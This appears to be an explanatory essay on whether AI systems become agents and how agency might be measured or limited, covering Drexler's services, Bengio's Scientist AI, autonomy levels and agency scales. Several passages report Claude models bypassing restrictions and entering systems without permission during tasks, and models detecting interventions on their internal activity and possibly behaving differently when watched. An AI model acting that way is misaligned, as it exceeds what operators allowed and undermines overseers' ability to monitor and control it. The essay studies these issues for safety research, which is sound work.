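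A review posted with Soares's essay gives three reasons its conclusion might not be alarming. An AI might pursue a long-term goal but care more about acting with integrity. Its drive might never make turning against people seem worthwhile. Or developers might keep people involved instead of building systems that complete long tasks by themselves, an approach related to Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI and Eric Drexler's model of AI as a set of separate services. The reviewer thinks all three are possible in principle but difficult in practice.

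Language models have also made one part of the problem look easier than Soares and Yudkowsky's circle had expected. In the discussion of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a commenter recalled Soares's 2017 account of how hard it would be to make an AI fill a cauldron without flooding the room. The commenter expected a robot running on a language model to be doing this on request soon, and to stop when asked, because such models interpret instructions with a good deal of common sense. That weakens the fourth premise for ordinary requests, though a model can understand what people mean and still not act on it.

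The disagreement about Soares's essay was hard to settle because the two sides had no agreed way to measure agency, a problem that the measures of agency were meant to solve. One critic offered to bet that AI would soon write good novels while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Another participant replied that nobody could yet say how to measure "tool-like", and that this was most of what the two sides disagreed about.

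### The record to late 2026

Karnofsky's prediction did well at first. The AI systems that became popular in 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions, and some of those who compared the predictions in 2023 gave him credit for foreseeing this. But one of them added that developers were already turning these systems into agents as fast as they could because there was so much money in it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives later examples. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to an "age of AI agents". Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well, but companies' decision to sell agents doesn't show that a tool would have been less intelligent.

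The same supplement cites METR's work testing AI models as a sign that models are becoming more agent-like, on the grounds that longer tasks require more initiative. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers measure a task's length by timing skilled people on it, and the model may take much less time. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development. Their November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

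Long tasks seldom go smoothly, so models that complete longer ones have probably become better at recovering from setbacks. To that extent the trend supports Soares's link between long tasks and behavioural wanting. But METR chose every task and scored only whether the model succeeded. A model that stopped as soon as it had finished would have the same time horizon as one that then pursued its own aims. The time horizon therefore measures capability, and it can't show whether agency, beyond recovering from setbacks, has risen with it.

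METR also gave models work that called for more judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models were therefore much better at reaching a target someone had set than at working out what was worth doing. A person who sets the targets still contributes something, which is the arrangement Karnofsky had in mind, but training may close this gap in ability.

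In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes Claude models that bypassed restrictions or entered systems without permission while pursuing their tasks. This is evidence for the part of Soares's argument about obstacles, since the models treated some limits as problems to get around. It is weaker evidence that models acquire goals other than those people give them, because these models were mostly pursuing the assigned task too hard.

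The best recent evidence for highly capable tools comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which they say is too little for the teams of 10,000 AI agents that produced some earlier results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

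A mathematician asks a question, the system returns a proof, and people decide what to do with it. This is very close to Karnofsky's picture of a tool, even though OpenAI calls the system an agent. It also avoids part of Yudkowsky's worry that people would have to take answers on faith, because 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But plans for curing a disease or running a company can't be checked this way.

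The mathematics results give Karnofsky less support on how such a system comes to exist. A model that works on a proof for hours from a single prompt has to notice dead ends and return to the problem, so it shows behavioural wanting within the task. Its developers may have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to produce that persistence, as Gwern's argument about learning would suggest. People can use the finished model as a tool, but anyone who connected it to something other than a mathematics problem could use the same persistence there.

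## Proposals to limit agency while keeping capability

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed organising AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as a mathematics problem that ends when the proof is done. Other services might translate text or design machine parts, and some would develop new services as people needed them. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligent mind. Agents would be one product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

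Drexler gives translation as his example of a safe service that could become superhuman. A translator may need broad knowledge of the world to choose the right word, but it can apply all of that knowledge to the text it is translating. Drexler accepts that each service can be modelled as an agent, even a perfectly rational one. But he argues that the service's goal can stay small however much reasoning it uses to pursue that goal, and that a system of such agents need not act as a single agent with one overall goal.

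Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a system's choices can be predicted by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random, could test whether a service's goal is narrow. A translation service should score high for accurate translation and close to zero for everything else. Suppose it often has to choose between two equally accurate phrasings, one of which makes customers more likely to renew their subscriptions. If it picks that phrasing half the time, its MEG for renewals is zero. If it picks it 80% of the time, its MEG for renewals is 0.278 bits per choice, although its translations are just as accurate. The test would detect this only if someone thought to check renewals.

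Testing each service separately would also miss goals that belong to the whole collection. If someone connects a planning service, a programming service and a service that checks results, the three could pursue a project for months. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding such emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. A researcher would have to measure the connected services as one system.

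Drexler also argued that a service can find the best advice without making it as persuasive as possible. The service would rank each option by what would happen if the client chose it, like the tool in the previous section that scored plans as if people would follow them. He warned that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

### Scientist AI and the three pillars

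Developers have mostly chosen general-purpose agents over bounded services. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that would be just as general but only explain and predict. This "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts estimate the uncertainty of their outputs. The system could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building more intelligent AI safely.

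Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit institute LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero describes agency as having three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. In its design, LawZero limits the first two and pursues the third. LawZero's definition includes intelligence in agency, so its claim is that engineers can separate the pillars from one another. Each pillar therefore needs its own measurement.

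Empowerment is a natural measure of affordances. A system that answers every question with a whole-number percentage has 101 possible answers, so its empowerment over its screen is at most log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits per question. If it serves as a guardrail that can only allow or block another system's action, the limit is 1 bit per decision. But thousands of decisions could add up to a lot of influence, so the design also has to limit goal-directedness.

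*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to keep a predictor from picking up human drives such as self-preservation, which ordinary language models may acquire by learning to continue human writing. The method labels training data by source. If a company writes that its dam is safe, the data records that the company wrote this on a certain date. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts. The predictor treats "the dam is safe" as a hypothesis that might explain what the company wrote, and a user can ask how probable that hypothesis is rather than what people would say about it.

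The second requirement is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between saved versions of it based on which did better after release. They can add later observations to the data for a new round of training, but only as further facts for the predictor to explain.

### Predictions that come true because someone made them

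Bengio and colleagues explain the need for this rule with an example in which a number rises or falls by one at each step. The predictor publishes a forecast of the chance of a rise, and any forecast from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 7 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 7 and 25% whenever it is above, and its forecasts would always be right.

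Suppose a predictor can forecast only 25% or 75%. A predictor that steers to 7 has a MEG of 1 bit for each forecast it makes away from 7, while one that chooses at random has a MEG of zero. Both are equally accurate, so an accuracy test could not distinguish them.

Bengio and colleagues use a condition they call consequence-invariance, which is meant to exclude steering. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the predictor's starting assumptions, swapping them must not change how it answers. In this example the swap is a reflection around zero. Any pull towards 7 on one side requires an equal pull towards −7 on the other, so the predictor can't steer to 7 from everywhere. They acknowledge that it could still steer to zero, which the reflection leaves unchanged. They also say the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they require it of the training process because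 a partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it.

A general objection to tool AI is that its answers also affect the world. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. An election forecast would then describe how people would have voted without the AI. This removes the AI's opportunity to steer the result, but the forecast may be wrong about the real election once people have read it.

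The 2026 design lets the predictor take its own influence into account. If several forecasts would each come true, a separate program chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. The whole system then steers events, and its MEG for avoiding that harm should be high, but the goal is in the written rules rather than in the trained network.

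### Agency that nobody intended

A predictor might still acquire a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues address this with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If untrained, randomly initialised predictors were sorted into groups with about the same training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

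They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. To let a chatbot damage the mental health of 100 users, for example, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the share could be far larger. A predictor that never recognised slow manipulation as harmful would make all 10,000 mistakes because of one flaw. If one predictor in a million had that flaw, R would be at least one in a million. Training should penalise the flaw, because the design requires the training data to include questions about safety, but this depends on how well those questions cover slow manipulation.

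Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching many predictors with similar training errors for dangerous ones. This search could show that R is large but could not prove that it is small.

The bound also concerns harm rather than agency. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of a particular harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no predictions. A predictor that steered a number to 7 would count as safe unless someone had listed that outcome as a harm.

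### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI by November 2026. The July paper lists requirements for the program that labels the training data, but gives no finished algorithm for it and leaves experiments to future work. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million in September, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems.

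The evidence that the pillars can be separated is therefore still theoretical. A convincing demonstration would show that, when several answers are equally accurate, a Scientist AI is less goal-directed than an ordinary model that predicts equally well.

### Levels of autonomy

Developers can also limit what an existing agent does without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role:

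| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
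| 5 | Observer | The agent never asks, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

One proposal describes a research assistant at each of five levels of agency, with the same model and tools throughout. At Level 1 it suggests search terms while the user investigates a question, and at Level 5 it produces a finished report on the same question by itself.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools can still have little autonomy if it asks its user before every step.

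A developer can lower an agent's autonomy level without changing the model, so this kind of limit can leave the model's capability intact. Whether it limits anything in practice depends on the user. If a user approves 99% of an agent's requests, the entropy of the user's answers is only 0.081 bits per request, so the answers can't have much influence on what happens. The approval rate may be high because the agent asks only for sensible things, or because the user has stopped reading the requests. Adding some requests that the user should refuse would show which is true.

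Feng and colleagues recognise this problem of "rubber stamping". They also point out that if a Level 4 agent needs just one approval to start earning money for itself, it is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs none.

One proposal is for an outside body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and setting, so adding a tool could invalidate it.

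For the tests, they sketch an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first works alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a required score. The amount of help it needs determines its autonomy level. They have not tested this method, and it may not separate autonomy from capability as they intend. An agent given a weaker model might need more help to reach the required score, so its measured autonomy would fall even though the rules about when it must ask had stayed the same.

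### Turning agency down inside a model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to change the model's behaviour directly. They divide agency into three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking people) and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail). Each would have an "agency slider", which would work as follows:

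1. Train one probe to read the dimension from the model's internal activity, and another to find a direction in that activity that raises or lowers it.
2. Set a target between −1 and 1.
3. While the model is working, shift its activity along that direction.
4. Adjust the size of the shift until the first probe's reading matches the target.

Yida Chen and co-authors had already used probes to read and alter a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and income group. Boddy and Joseph hypothesize that this approach could extend to agency, but they do not test it experimentally.

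A probe score that matches the target would not show that the slider works, because altering a model's internal activity might change the score without changing what the model does. GPT-OSS-20B's moves on the grid, for instance, were hard to change by altering its internal map. Researchers could test a slider better by putting obstacles in the model's way and counting how often it tries again, while checking its skill on short problems without obstacles.

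Even a slider that passed this test might reduce capability on long tasks. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, a system that stopped at the first obstacle almost never finished, however good it was at each step. Boddy and Joseph describe agency as independent of intelligence, but their definition of persistence includes adapting one's strategy, which is partly a skill.

They argue that probes of internal activity are harder for a deceptive model to fool than tests of its output. But in an experiment by LawZero, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had masked part of their activity or added noise to it, and could say which sentence was affected. The experiment didn't involve sliders, but a model that noticed one might behave differently while it was on.

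Boddy and Joseph suggest four uses for the measurements: compulsory tests before release, separate limits for different industries, insurance premiums that rise with agency, and an absolute ceiling on agency. A ceiling requires a unit that means the same thing in every model, but their unit is the shift that changes a probe's reading by one standard deviation on a standard set of tests. If one model's readings vary ten times as much as another's, the same setting could produce very different changes in behaviour.

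### What a system does when nobody asks

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores existing products, mostly from their documentation. The July 2026 scale rates a system on seven dimensions: how far it processes information without a prompt, keeps a continuous memory and identity, responds to its surroundings, starts contact with people, produces creative work unasked, models its own abilities and states, and sets its own goals. The levels are dormant (0), responsive (1), following set rules or schedules (2), adapting to context (3), self-directed (4) and sovereign (5), meaning that the system sets and revises its own goals. Each product gets an Active score for its behaviour in use and an Ambient score for its behaviour while idle. The table gives the averages over the seven dimensions.

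| System | Active | Ambient |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Siri's Active score is slightly higher than ChatGPT's, though few people would call Siri more capable. Presgraves explains ChatGPT's low score by distinguishing the model, which is highly capable, from the product, which mostly waits for messages. The scale thus measures something other than capability. It also differs from Feng and colleagues' levels, which describe how much a user takes part in a task.

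An Ambient score of 4 requires passing the Idle-Gap Test, in which a researcher removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does something that comes from its internal state. Only Airi, a companion program, passed. Airi runs on a timer, but Presgraves argues that the timer only gives it computing time and does not determine what it does. A rater who counted the timer as a trigger rather than as part of the system would lower the affected ratings from 4 to 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's 4s, its Ambient average would fall to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

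Presgraves also developed Airi and was the only rater. The Airi scores come from about eleven months of use, and the others from documentation and observed product behaviour as of May 2026. Presgraves discloses this and describes the scores as provisional. Airi's lead is weak evidence until independent raters repeat the assessment. The task agents' low idle scores are more believable because their idle activity came from schedules that anyone can look up.

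### Adding agency to a finished tool

All these limits apply to a system as its developers release it, but a user can build something else from it. A short program could turn an accurate predictor, or a language model that gives advice, into an agent. A more accurate predictor would make a more capable agent, and no test of the predictor alone would detect that agent.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument covers only goals that arise within the predictor, not misuse or the safety of agents that people build around it. They want any agency that a task requires to be in code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each proposed action. Gwern argues that agents learn better because they choose their own data. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code can search databases or run experiments, as long as training never rewards the predictor for its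 effects on the world. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

Drexler concedes that AI services could make it easier to build dangerous agents, but argues that such agents would probably appear in a world that already had superintelligent services, which could help to contain them. That would require the services to be controlled by people willing to use them for this purpose, and those people to act in time. Certificates would require a new assessment when someone adds a tool to an agent, but someone trying to avoid the limits would be unlikely to apply for one.

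### Low on one scale and high on another

A Scientist AI working as a guardrail could score low on some of these scales and high on others. It has at most 1 bit of influence per decision, and it does nothing until another system proposes an action, so it would fail the Idle-Gap Test. But if it blocks actions and no one reviews its decisions, it operates at Level 5 autonomy. If it also acquired a goal in training, its MEG for that goal could be high.

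Low idle scores can be just as misleading about agents that work on tasks. The incidents in which Claude models bypassed restrictions happened while the models were pursuing tasks, and an Ambient score does not measure behaviour during tasks.

The proposals score the dimensions of agency separately. Presgraves never combines the Active and Ambient averages, and considers the full set of ratings more meaningful than either average. Boddy and Joseph would set the level of each dimension individually, so that an agent running critical infrastructure might have high persistence but little independence. A legal limit on agency would then need a separate limit for each dimension, and it could omit an important one. None of Boddy and Joseph's three dimensions, for example, covers which tools an agent can use, so a system could stay below all three limits and still have access to a power grid.
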